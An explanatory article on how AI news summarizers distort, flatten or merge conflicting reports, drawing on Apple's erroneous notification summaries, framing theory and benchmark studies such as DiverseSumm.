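# Faithfulness and framing when AI systems summarize conflicting news coverage

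## How AI systems turn several news reports into one summary

An AI summarizer is any system that condenses news with a language model, a program that learns to write from large amounts of text. The term covers phone features and browser buttons that summarize news, search engines that write an answer above their links, and assistants, which are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Perplexity that answer questions, often after searching the web. More and more people get some of their news this way. The source reports often disagree, because outlets talk to different witnesses, publish at different hours and differ on what matters, but most readers see only the summary.

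The best-known early failure occurred on Apple's phones. Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, reached the UK in December 2024, and one feature rewrote an app's waiting alerts as a single line on the lock screen. That same week, as BBC News reported in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, some readers received a line under the BBC's name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York, had not shot himself. The other two items in the line, on Syria and South Korea, were correct. BBC News' *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* later compared the false line with a genuine BBC alert, which described the "CEO shooting suspect" in an "angry outburst outside court". The genuine alert mentioned a shooting and Mangione, but Apple's model added the claim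 that he had shot himself.

Other errors were just as close to their source text. One summary reduced a New York Times story about an arrest warrant from the International Criminal Court to "Netanyahu arrested". In January 2025 an alert announced that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, when he had won only the semi-final. BBC News reported in *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* that another alert said "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal" had come out as gay. Nadal is Spanish, and the alert was apparently based on a story about the Brazilian player Joao Lucas Reis da Silva.

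Apple did not answer the BBC's December complaint until January, when it promised a clearer label on the summaries. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, objected that a label only shifts the job of checking to the reader. The feature then summarized a Washington Post alert as "Pete Hegseth fired", a line that SAN's *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* reproduced. On 16 January Apple suspended the feature for all news and entertainment apps, which BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* called a rare U-turn.

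Apple restored the feature in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025 with a warning in red, which 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* quoted: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* was unimpressed by the test version, describing "more strange news snippets". In the public release that September, a footer on each news summary named Apple Intelligence as its writer. A month later, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* reported that its writer, who used to see about one wrong summary a week across all apps, could not recall one since the return and had found no public complaints. Apple's release notes for iOS 27, which 9to5Mac's *iOS 27* reprinted in September 2026, list no change to news summaries.

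None of this gives an error rate. The known mistakes come from screenshots that people happened to post, and the BBC could not verify the one involving the New York Times. Apple has not said how many reports of errors it received. Outsiders cannot go back and count the errors because each summary depends on which alerts have piled up on a user's phone, which makes nearly every summary unique. For the same reason, the lack of publicized mistakes since September 2025 is weak evidence that errors have become rarer.

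For *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, tested the underlying model directly by having it summarize 200 machine-written news stories. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when that person was White, 64% when Black, and over 80% when Hispanic or Asian. AI Forensics acknowledges that its test texts were artificial and that real alerts may read differently, as AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial gender biases* pointed out. The result is still useful because it shows an uneven pattern in what the model keeps, which fact-checking would miss because each summary may be correct.

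### From search results to a finished answer

Apple's feature had a simpler task than an answer engine has. It grouped alerts from one app at a time (MacRumors, *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News*, 2025), so each summary drew on one outlet, and the stories in the published examples were about unrelated events. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) defines an answer engine as a system that takes a question in ordinary language and returns a single written answer, with its claims credited to web sources. To produce that answer, the system has to find articles, choose passages from them, write the text and attach citations, and it can lose or alter a source at any of these steps.

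The system first rewords the user's question and runs its own search. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) tracked the answers of several engines daily for 90 days and found that every page ChatGPT cited was one its own search had retrieved. ChatGPT's searches almost never returned the pages that Google or Bing return, and the same was true even of Google's Gemini. The study used commercial questions about home internet and business software, so its figures may not apply to news, but the dependence on retrieval probably does. If the search misses an outlet, the system is very unlikely to cite that outlet's report, however good it is.

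Web pages are long, and many systems pass on only part of each. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, a study of how models handle disagreeing search results, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) divided each page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with a new window starting every 256 tokens. A second model turns the user's question and each window into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a score for how closely they match, and the system passes on the window with the highest score. The researchers used this method because the short snippets under Google's results were worse. For the question "When did Toyota first come?" the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, which looked like a contradiction, but the full articles showed that the dates belonged to different things, such as separate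 divisions of the company and its first car.

Longer windows reduce that problem but don't remove it. Windows are scored by their similarity to the question, so a sentence such as "police gave no evidence for this" may be left out because its window scored second. In *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023) tested models on sets of ten articles about one event. For models that could not take in all ten at once, they cut even more text, keeping only the five most important sentences of each article for the model to summarize.

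Apple's errors happened at the composing step, when the model shortens, rewords and joins the material it has received. The model does not treat all of that material alike. *What Drives AI Citations?* showed in controlled experiments that changing the order of the sources, or the brand names in them, changed what the models chose.

Citations come last, and a link can appear beside a sentence that the linked page does not support. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) therefore notes that citation quality needs checking claim by claim. Even when the page supports the sentence, the reader can be misinformed. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) gives the example of an answer that recommends a product based on a paid affiliate's review. The citation passes because the review does recommend the product, but the reader isn't told about the payment.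 In news summaries, the missing context is often who made the claim. For example, a summary may state as fact something that the cited article attributes to the police.

Summarizing a single article skips much of this, because the reader has already picked the article and a checker needs only that article to test the summary. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested 41,331 summaries from three browsers' summary functions in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. A language model split each summary into sentences and compared each sentence with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%, and the remaining 14.7% contained something the article could not confirm. Xia and colleagues call the first figure accuracy, but it measures faithfulness, the degree to which the sources support each statement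 in a summary. Accuracy is whether a statement is true of the world, so a perfectly faithful summary of a mistaken article is inaccurate.

Their figure is weak evidence about answers built on many articles, because the system must also decide which reports to use and what to do when they disagree. A checker must also identify which source a sentence came from before judging whether that source supports it.

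### Three ways for reports to disagree

A source conflict exists when two or more reports answer the same question in ways that cannot all be right, or make different judgments. How to handle the conflict depends on why the reports differ. Cattan and colleagues collected 458 search queries with their top Google results and had trained annotators label the disagreement in each set. With some regrouping, their categories give three kinds of conflict that matter for news.

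Some reports state incompatible facts. One page in the collection dates the premiere of a television season to 4 April 2017 and another to 30 May, which is when the season ended. A good answer leaves out the wrong date. Other reports differ because they were written at different times. Pages on how many countries recognize same-sex marriage gave 35, 37 and 38, and it is sensible to prefer the newest count. Sources can also differ in interpretation and reach opposite conclusions on the same question. Cattan and colleagues want the answer to describe such disputes neutrally. They keep a separate category for answers that only look opposed and can all be true, like the Toyota dates, and a summary should not present those as a debate.

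Only 5 of the 458 sets contained a plain falsehood, compared with 62 that had outdated pages and 115 that had opposing opinions or research findings. The team chose the queries for the study, so these counts don't show how often each case occurs naturally. The team suggests that search engines push false pages down the rankings.

The advice to drop the wrong source is hard to apply to breaking news, because on the evening of a disputed event nobody may know which source is wrong. Until evidence arrives, a summary should handle incompatible factual claims in the way Cattan and colleagues reserve for opinions, by giving both versions and attributing each to its source. Once the evidence clearly favours one version, presenting the two as equally supported is false balance.

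Models are not very good at telling the kinds of conflict apart. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems on 406 of the same queries. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right category for 70.0% of them, and eleven cheaper models, built to choose among fixed options, did so for between 50.0% and 67.0%. Publication dates had no measurable effect on the cheaper models' choices, even though one of the categories is about age.

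### One march, four summaries

To distinguish the ways a summary can fail, suppose three outlets cover the same march. Report A quotes the police, who say marchers threw bottles first and 12 officers were hurt. Report B quotes the organizers, who say police charged a peaceful march and 60 marchers were hurt. Report C quotes a hospital that treated 31 people and could not say how the violence started.

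The three numbers can all be right, since they count officers, marchers and patients, and not everyone with an injury goes to hospital. A and B do conflict over who started the violence. The hospital's uncertainty is compatible with either version.

A first summarizer produces this:

> A hospital confirmed that marchers started the violence by throwing bottles. It treated 31 people.

This is a distortion, because the summary states something its source does not support. The hospital did not confirm this. Apple's false headlines were also distortions, and its darts alert shows why faithfulness and accuracy need separate names. The alert said Littler had won the final, but the source story was about a semi-final. He did win the final later that day, which made the claim true, but the alert was still unfaithful to its source.

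A second summarizer is more careful:

> Police and marchers clashed at a march, leaving dozens of people hurt.

This summary contains no errors and would pass a sentence-by-sentence check against the reports, but it leaves out the dispute. This is flattening, the removal of differences in claim, emphasis or tone, so that the reader cannot tell the sources disagreed. Measuring it requires a second metric, coverage, which is the share of the sources' differing answers that appears in the summary. Huang and colleagues calculate coverage by writing questions that the articles answer differently and counting how many of the answers the summary includes. The reports give three answers to "Who started the violence?" (the marchers, the police, unclear), and this summary includes none of them. A summary that retold only report A would score one out of three, and the reader still could not tell that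 the sources disagreed.

The third version reads best:

> Marchers threw bottles and police responded by charging the crowd. The violence left 72 people hurt, 31 of whom needed hospital treatment.

The summarizer has merged the reports, joining claims from different sources into an account that no outlet gave. The police did not mention a charge, and the organizers did not mention bottles. The word "responded" implies that the police did not start the confrontation. The summarizer got 72 by adding a police count to an organizers' count, and the last clause assumes that all the hospital's patients were among those 72. Merging is hard to catch because a checker who takes the claims one at a time will find a source for nearly all of them. The bottles are in A, the charge is in B and the 31 patients are in C. Links to all three reports would make the paragraph look unusually well supported.

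The last version uses attribution, which means saying in the summary which source or speaker made a claim:

> Police say that marchers threw bottles first and that 12 officers were injured. Organizers say that police charged a peaceful march and that 60 marchers were injured. A hospital treated 31 people and could not say how the violence began.

This attributed version is faithful and covers all three answers. Its report of the police claim would stay true even if a video later proved the claim false by showing that the police charged first. But at 40 words, compared with 12 for the flattened version, it is too long for a lock screen. It is also not entirely neutral, because it opens with the police and keeps the organizers' word "peaceful". Such choices are part of the frame, which is the selection and emphasis by which a text defines a problem, its cause, a judgment on it and a remedy.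 A summary can change the frame and still score perfectly on both faithfulness and coverage.

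## What framing theory says a summary can change

Framing theory is about choices, such as which side a summary mentions first, that can affect whom a reader blames even when every sentence is true. It predates language models by decades, so its evidence comes from human writers and speakers, but it provides terms for describing these choices and experiments on how they affect opinion.

### From frames in the mind to frames in a text

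The best-known early account of framing is the sociologist Erving Goffman's *Frame Analysis* (1974). Goffman's frames were the schemes of interpretation that people use to recognize and label what goes on around them. Someone who sees an eye quickly close and open may take it for a blink, which is a physical event, or a wink, which is a message, and their response depends on which frame they apply.

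In *Framing*, Entman (1993) applied the idea to texts and gave the definition that most news research now uses. A text frames an issue by selecting some aspects of reality and making them more "salient", which means easier to notice, understand or remember. Framing has four functions, which are to define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgment and recommend a remedy. Entman's example is American foreign news during the cold war, which treated certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned their "atheistic aggression" and recommended US support for the other side. A text need not perform all four functions, and many of its sentences may perform none.

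Writers make a point more salient by placing it early, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol. A summarizer interferes with all three. It picks a new opening, and it may give one clause each to a point the article made five times and a point it made once. But a frame in the text does not guarantee an effect on the reader. As Entman cautions, people also bring their own frames, which can make an obscure remark stand out or a prominent one hard to take in.

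Researchers distinguish two kinds of framing. Equivalence framing presents the same information in different words. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised the classic demonstration, in which participants read that a disease would probably kill 600 people and chose between two programs. Program A would save 200 people for certain. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so both programs would save 200 on average. As Entman recounts, 72% chose A. When other participants read about the same programs in terms of deaths, with the certain option described as "400 people will die", only 22% chose that option.

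Emphasis framing presents different facts or considerations to the reader. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with two messages about smoking, one about the smoker's own health and one about the harm of second-hand smoke to the family. Both can be true, but they give different information. A summarizer can also produce equivalence framing, for instance by turning "one in three survived" into "two in three died". But it mostly changes a frame through emphasis, because shortening a text means leaving information out.

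### The march, coded by function

Entman's four functions make it possible to say what frame each report of the march carried.

| Function | Report A (police) | Report B (organizers) | Report C (hospital) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Violence that hurt 12 officers | Violence that hurt 60 marchers | 31 people needing treatment |
| Cause | Marchers threw bottles first | Police charged the march | Unknown |
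| Judgment | Marchers at fault (implied) | Police at fault (implied by "peaceful") | None |
| Remedy | None | None | None |

A call to restrict marches, or to investigate the police, would fill the last row. Now consider this summary:

> Police say that marchers threw bottles first and that 12 officers were hurt. A hospital treated 31 people.

The reports fully support both sentences, but only the police frame remains. The summary leaves out the organizers and the hospital's statement that it could not say how the violence started. It still includes the hospital's number, so the 31 patients now look like casualties of the bottle-throwing, and a fact from one report supports another report's frame.

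The coverage metric would catch this, with a score of one out of three. It would not catch the following version:

> Police say that marchers threw bottles first and that 12 officers were hurt. A hospital treated 31 people but could not say how the violence began. Organizers say police charged.

The summary includes all three answers, but it still presents the problem as injured officers, because it omits the 60 injured marchers and gives the organizers only four words at the end. Entman draws the same distinction in journalism between including scattered opposing facts and challenging the dominant frame. Reporters who only include scattered opposing facts can follow every rule of objectivity and still leave most of the audience unable to weigh the situation fairly.

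Coverage also misses whatever all the sources leave out. According to Entman, American political leaders argued before the Gulf War of 1991 over whether to attack Iraq soon or try sanctions first. Hardly any of them proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, and the idea did not meet the usual standards of newsworthiness. A summary of newspapers from that time could have described the whole dispute with perfect attribution without telling readers that another remedy was possible.

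### What frames do to readers

The experiment closest to the march example used news coverage of a rally by the Ku Klux Klan, an American white supremacist group. In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) showed participants one of two local television reports about the rally. One report treated it as a matter of free speech and the other as a disruption of public order. Participants who saw the free speech report expressed more tolerance for the Klan. A second experiment, with a simulated electronic news service, gave the same result.

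Nelson and colleagues also looked at how the frames worked. The reports changed how important public order seemed, but not how readily ideas such as free speech and public order came to mind. This suggests that knowing both sides of an issue does not fully protect readers from the framing of a summary. A reader may know that free speech and safety are both at stake and still give more weight to whichever one the text emphasizes.

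Each person in these experiments saw only one frame, but in a public dispute people usually hear from both sides. Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, therefore gave some survey respondents one frame, some the opposing frame and some both. When asked whether a hate group should be able to hold a political rally, 85% said yes if the question stressed free speech, and 45% did if it stressed the risk of violence. People who got both considerations gave answers that followed their own general principles more closely than did people who got only one, so hearing both sides seems to have helped them work out where they stood.

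Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, found that competing arguments do not always cancel each other out. Their participants, adults and college students, read about managing urban growth or about an extremist group's right to rally. The researchers had first asked other people to rate how persuasive the arguments were, and then combined strong and weak ones in different numbers. Strength mattered more than repetition. Strong arguments on opposite sides tended to offset each other, but a weak argument did little against a strong one and sometimes drove people further toward the strong side. "Strong" here means only that people found an argument persuasive, not that it was true.

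These results suggest that if a summarizer passes on only one frame, opinion should shift toward that frame, and a single exposure may be enough, because repetition added little. The size of the shift is much harder to predict. The 40-point gap in the rally survey arose when the question itself raised the consideration just before people answered, whereas news readers usually have more time to forget a summary or hear something else.

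If a summarizer passes on all the frames, readers should end up closer to their own values, provided that the summary keeps the arguments comparably strong. This is hard to do because an argument's persuasiveness often depends on a detail, such as a count of the injured or a named witness, and summarizers cut details. A summary that gives the police account with its evidence and the organizers' account as a bare denial sets a strong argument against a weak one, and Chong and Druckman's results suggest that the denial could be useless or even counterproductive.

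The effect of a bland substitute, such as "police and marchers clashed", is the hardest to predict because none of these experiments tested one directly. Readers who get no explanation might rely on what they already believe about police and protesters, in which case the summary would leave existing divisions unchanged. But "clashed" is also a frame that defines the problem as mutual violence and omits the cause, so some readers might conclude that both sides were equally to blame. The theory allows either outcome, and finding out which occurs would require an experiment on actual summaries.

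Attribution complicates all three predictions. In *Who Said What?*, Hartman and Weber (2009) found signs that a frame's effect depends partly on whether its speaker shares the audience's identity, though their results were mixed when people saw competing frames together. A summary that drops the speaker's name removes a cue readers would have used to accept or discount the claim. Leaving out the name could make a frame more influential among people who distrust the speaker and less influential among the speaker's supporters.

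### Slanted words and slanted selection

The experiments used frames that researchers had picked for their contrast. Framing in real articles is subtler, and Fan, White and colleagues (2019), in *In Plain Sight*, tried to mark exactly where the slant appears. To build their dataset, BASIL, they collected 100 sets of three articles, each covering one event as reported by Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post between 2010 and 2019. Annotators who did not know which outlet had published each article marked every passage that tended to change a reader's feelings about one of the main people or groups in the story.

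It distinguishes lexical bias, in the wording, from informational bias, in the choice of content. A Fox sentence about a debate in which the politician Paul Ryan faced "a barrage of Biden grins, guffaws, snickers and interruptions" shows lexical bias, which an editor could remove while still reporting the event. Rewording does not remove informational bias. For example, when Democratic presidential candidates demanded the release of the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, Fox added that several of them were also using petitions to collect new supporters and their email addresses. That detail would be harmless in an article about campaign methods, but here it implies opportunism.

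Of the 1,727 passages the annotators marked, 72.3% were informational bias, with similar shares at all three outlets. Nearly half of the informational bias was in quotations, which let journalists include an opinion without voicing it themselves. Lexical bias was concentrated in the first quarter of articles, while informational bias appeared throughout. *Sentence-level Media Bias Analysis with Event Relation Graph* (2024), which reused the dataset, counted 1,623 biased sentences out of 7,977, or about one in five.

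A summarizer can easily remove lexical bias because it rewrites sentences anyway, but it can less easily remove bias that comes from the selection of facts. A summary of the Fox article might read, "Democratic candidates called for the report's release and collected supporters' email addresses." This sentence contains no loaded words, so a measure that looks only for charged language would rate it as neutral. Yet it keeps the original article's implication and gives it a larger share of the text. Attribution does not solve the problem either, because opinions that are accurately quoted and correctly credited often convey informational bias.

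Leaving the email addresses out instead would give a more even-handed account of the event but a less complete picture of what Fox published. That may help a reader who wants to learn what happened, but a reader comparing how outlets covered the story would lose the information they need.

In Fan and colleagues' study, two annotators working separately seldom marked the same passages. Their overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.34 for informational bias and 0.14 for lexical bias. The annotators then discussed each set and agreed on joint labels, and the discussions revealed that they had sometimes marked a policy they disliked as bias against the politician who held it. The counts therefore depend on what these annotators agreed on, and other annotators would probably have produced somewhat different ones.

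To decide whether a detail was relevant or slanted, the annotators checked the other two articles in the set and took the detail to be relevant if another outlet had included it. This rule is sensible for labelling but would be risky for summarizing, because a detail found in only one report may be an exclusive. In the march example, only report C said that the cause was unknown, so a summarizer that kept only what several outlets shared would have dropped the most cautious statement available.

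### Whether "frame" is too loose to measure

Critics within the field doubt that "frame" means anything precise enough to study. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, urged researchers to abandon the general term. Michael Cacciatore told the University of Georgia that the concept had become "incredibly broad" and had blended with agenda-setting (the media's influence on which issues people consider important) and priming (their influence on the standards people use to judge). He and his coauthors would limit framing to equivalence framing, where only the presentation varies. In the disease problem, for example, only the wording can explain the result. When two news reports differ in emphasis, they also differ in content, so a change of opinion might just mean that people learned different facts.

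In his prologue to *Framing public life*, Stephen Reese had earlier defended the breadth of the concept as a strength because it lets researchers connect journalists, texts, audiences and culture. That is a reason to keep using the term, but it does not help anyone decide whether a particular summary changed a frame. Kunjar and colleagues argue more practically that strictly equivalent statements cover too little of what journalists do. This objection applies even more strongly to summaries, which almost never contain the same information as their sources. Under the narrow definition, hardly any summary could be said to reframe anything, and the effects described above would need another name.

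Kunjar and colleagues also tested whether people can agree on emphasis frames. Two of the researchers read a sample of American news articles about the 2022 mpox epidemic and defined seven frames, such as "public health failure" and "racial disparities and stigmatizing name", spelling out Entman's four elements for each. They then separately labelled 100 articles. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), was 0.57 at first. After they discussed their differences and labelled again, it rose to 0.84, which Kunjar and colleagues count as near perfect.

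Language models did less well against the final human labels. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.63 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.52. Those models date from 2025, and current ones may be better. The models had the most trouble with several of the frames that the two people had also disagreed about at first. Claude scored 0.95 on racial disparities but 0.42 on epidemic preparedness. Any automatic measure of frames in summaries should therefore report its reliability for each frame, because a model can score well on average and still identify some frames poorly.

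The study partly answers the objection by showing that two people can, after some effort, learn to apply a written definition consistently. But those two people had also written the definitions, and their consistency does not prove that ordinary readers see the same frames. The critics are right that "the summary changed the frame" is too vague to test. A more specific claim, such as "the summary kept the police's account of the cause and dropped the organizers'", can be checked against the reports, and the only part of the theory it requires is Entman's list of functions.

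### Judging a summary without a neutral account

A deeper objection is that calling a summary slanted requires an unslanted version to compare it with, and every account is selective. Entman accepts the premise in discussing opinion polls, whose results shift with the framing of the question. He argues that finding the public's "real" view would require agreement on which frame was the most accurate, fair and complete, and that such agreement is unlikely.

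A summary can, however, be compared with its sources, which are available, rather than with a neutral text. A reader can establish that three reports gave three accounts of the cause and that the summary kept one, without deciding which account is best. Entman suggests that journalists make two or more interpretations equally salient, so that even an inattentive reader can find them. This standard carries over well to summaries. It requires more than mentioning both interpretations, and the march summary that gave the organizers four words would fail it.

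Comparing a summary only with its sources can miss two problems. The system may have retrieved a lopsided selection, which the summary can still represent perfectly. The sources may also all share a frame, as news coverage did before the Gulf War. Checking for either problem requires looking beyond the retrieved articles, and someone then has to judge which further views deserve inclusion.

Giving two views equal salience can also be wrong. The best-known evidence is *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), a content analysis of how four leading US newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. About 53% of the articles in the sample gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation explained it, although scientists were far less divided. Boykoff and Boykoff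 argue that the newspapers helped pull public discussion away from the science by following the professional norm of balance. Each of the balanced articles could have quoted both camps accurately and still created this false balance.

AI summarizers could reproduce the problem even without a norm of balance. If a search returns one page that reflects the scientific consensus and one that rejects it, a system that gives each source a sentence makes lopsided evidence look evenly split. Counting pages is a poor remedy, since ten sites that reprint one agency report add no evidence to it. Readers won't reliably correct the impression either, because a false claim can be persuasive, and in Chong and Druckman's experiments the arguments people found persuasive prevailed.

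Inkstain's *boykoff revisited* (2008) disputed the scope of the finding. It accepted that the newspapers had misrepresented the science but objected that the study failed to separate what the science says from what ought to be done about it. Boykoff and Boykoff had treated both the human contribution to warming and the need for "mandatory and immediate action" as points of general scientific agreement. Research can establish that emissions warm the planet, but whether to respond with a tax, a ban or adaptation also depends on costs and values.

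Evidence can settle one of Entman's functions and leave the others open. A summary of climate coverage should state the human contribution to warming as established, but still set out the competing remedies and say who supports each. In the march example, a video showing that police charged first would settle the cause but not whether the charge was justified, so a summary that left out the police's reasons for charging would take a side.

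## Tests that give models conflicting articles

Many researchers skip the search step and give a model a fixed set of articles that they already know to differ. Because they know exactly which articles the model received, they can easily check whether its summary kept the police's account and dropped the organizers'. If an account is missing, the model must have left it out. However, these tests cannot show which articles a product would have found. They also lack the hidden instructions that companies add to a user's question, for instance about length or tone, so a model may do better or worse inside a product than in the test.

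### Building a test out of disagreement

The most direct test for news is DiverseSumm, the dataset for which Huang and colleagues devised their coverage metric. Earlier datasets mostly tested how well models summarized what the sources agreed on. Huang and colleagues wanted models to summarize the differences, and began with 400 stories from Google News, most from March 2023, with about 40 articles each.

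For every story, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo read a few representative articles and wrote 20 questions. It then extracted each article's answers, and a smaller model grouped the answers that meant the same thing. A question counted as valid only if at least 30% of the articles answered it and their answers varied. In a trial on ten stories, only 19 of about 200 questions were valid. The researchers then cut each story to ten articles, favouring those that answered the most questions. Finally, human annotators checked that each answer addressed its question and appeared in at least one article. This left 245 stories, with an average of 2.5 questions per story and 3.4 different answers per question.

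The 30% rule removes questions that only a few outlets covered, so DiverseSumm cannot show whether a summary drops an issue that a single newspaper raised. The answers it includes also don't always conflict. For example, one question is about what insulin prices mean for the wider healthcare system. One answer is that a legal cap on the price would save lives, and another is that companies may not keep putting people before profits. A reader could accept both. A low score therefore means that a summary lost some of the variety in the coverage, whether or not that variety included a dispute.

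### High faithfulness, low coverage

Huang and colleagues calculated faithfulness across a summary's sentences and coverage across the reference answers, which are all the answers recorded for the story. Suppose the march story came with two questions. "Who started the violence?" has three answers, as before, and "How many people were hurt?" also has three (12 officers, 60 marchers, 31 hospital patients), for a total of six reference answers.

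| Summary | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| People were hurt at a march. | 1/1 = 100% | 0/6 = 0% |
| Police say marchers threw bottles first. Twelve officers were hurt. The mayor condemned the violence. | 2/3 = 67% | 2/6 = 33% |
| Marchers threw bottles first. Police charged a peaceful march. It is unclear how the violence began. | 3/3 = 100% | 3/6 = 50% |

The first summary is perfectly faithful but omits the dispute. The second covers more but includes a mayor who appears in none of the reports. The third contradicts itself but scores higher than the second on both measures, because each of its sentences matches one report and neither measure requires attribution. A summary can therefore do well on DiverseSumm and still handle a conflict badly. A low coverage score, however, does mean that the summary left something out.

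Human raters scored four models. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had 95.6% faithfulness and 36.6% coverage. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16K, a weaker model that could take in all ten articles at once, had 98.4% faithfulness and 35.7% coverage. Two small open models had lower coverage, with 30.0% for LongChat-7B and 13.4% for Vicuna-7B. A story had about eight or nine reference answers on average, so a typical GPT-4 summary included about three of them.

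GPT-4 was at a disadvantage because it was one of the models that received only five sentences from each article. This cannot fully explain its coverage, because GPT-3.5 received the full text and covered no more. The researchers had also asked for the differences and adjusted the prompts by hand to get high coverage.

Models did better on "why" and "where" questions, whose answers often appear directly in an article, than on "how" and "what" questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that "how" and "what" questions are harder because they require a model to connect events and work out their implications. For the insulin story, GPT-3.5 reported the price cuts in detail but omitted most of the wider consequences the articles described.

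These results are now dated. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports new DiverseSumm results for four models, most of them from 2024. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o covered 55%, Claude 3 Sonnet 48%, GPT-3.5 33% and Llama 3.1 24%. The two sets of results are not directly comparable because the scoring changed. In the newer test, GPT-4o judged whether each summary answered a question and whether the answer matched the article. But GPT-3.5 scored 36% in the earlier test and 33% in the newer one, which suggests that the scales are similar. If so, GPT-4o was a real improvement on GPT-4, though it still missed nearly half of what the test looked for.

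### The models of 2026 against human writers

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models on DiverseSumm and four other datasets. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. For the news stories, the prompt required the models to include even information found in only some of the articles. If the articles disagreed about an important fact, the models had to give both versions and briefly attribute each.

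Three crowd workers rated each set of six summaries, one by a person and five by models, without knowing which was which. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The table shows the results for DiverseSumm as the human score minus the models' average score, so a positive number means the human summaries scored higher.

| Human summary | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
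|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference | +0.38 | +0.32 | −0.06 | +0.07 |
| Newly written | +0.44 | +0.38 | −0.08 | +0.08 |

The first row is hard to interpret. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues say that their human summaries came from the original dataset releases, but the DiverseSumm references that Huang and colleagues describe are questions and answers, not written summaries. The second row is better evidence because crowd workers wrote those summaries for the study from the same prompt as the models, with up to two hours per story and no AI tools. Raters found them more informative and more faithful than the models' summaries, but slightly less smooth to read.

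Both rows are based on only 24 stories, so the size of the gap for news is uncertain. Its direction is more certain, because the newly written summaries also did better on informativeness and faithfulness in each of the other four datasets. But two hours of human work is a high standard for comparison, since someone who reads an AI summary on a phone would otherwise probably have read one article or only the headlines.

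The researchers also used four automatic methods to split the summaries into single claims and check whether the articles supported each one. On DiverseSumm, the human summaries averaged 0.816 out of 1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.763, Claude 0.758, Qwen 0.753, Gemini 0.745 and Kimi 0.737. These scores are lower than GPT-4's 96% in 2023, but they don't show that models have become less faithful, because people judged whole sentences in 2023, whereas the automatic methods judged every claim inside a sentence and failed almost a fifth of the claims in the human summaries too.

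*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* gives no coverage score. Its closest measure, informativeness, rates whether a summary captures the points a knowledgeable reader would consider essential, so a summary could get a full score while omitting a disagreement that the raters thought minor. The results therefore cannot show whether GPT-5.4 covers more of the differing answers than GPT-4o. On the same dataset, Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, found that ordinary systems silently resolved conflicts that a purpose-built system reported.

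The 2026 models have another advantage that is hard to measure. The DiverseSumm stories are more than three years old, so the models may have been trained on them and on later news of how the events turned out. The tests ran between March and May 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since.

### When search results disagree

An assistant's search results may include old pages, opinion pieces and pages that do not answer the question, and they seldom consist of ten articles about one event. The 458 queries that Cattan and colleagues collected are closer to this situation because they came with real web pages. The team labelled the conflicts and tested whether models responded to each kind appropriately, for example by describing a dispute neutrally or by preferring the newest figure.

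Under a plain prompt, the best performer was Gemini 2.5 Flash in its "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it answers. It responded appropriately to 68% of the queries, but the results varied greatly by type:

| What the search results contained | Appropriate responses |
|---|---|
| Different answers that can all be true | 83.3% |
| No conflict | 78.4% |
| Outdated or false information | 74.2% |
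| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 36.2% |

As on DiverseSumm, the sources supported nearly all of the model's factual sentences (96%), but the answers often left out one side. In a sample of failures that the team read, the model gave only one view on disputed questions, or gave several but strongly favored one. In one example, a user asked where the hot dog originated. The answer covered only the Chicago-style hot dog, although the search results described a debate among historians and rival claims from Frankfurt and Vienna.

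The models also often made the opposite mistake, expressing doubt or listing several possibilities when the sources agreed or when one was just out of date. With an outdated source, such an answer creates a false balance between the old figure and the current one. A summarizer that hedged more would therefore do better on real disputes but worse on settled facts.

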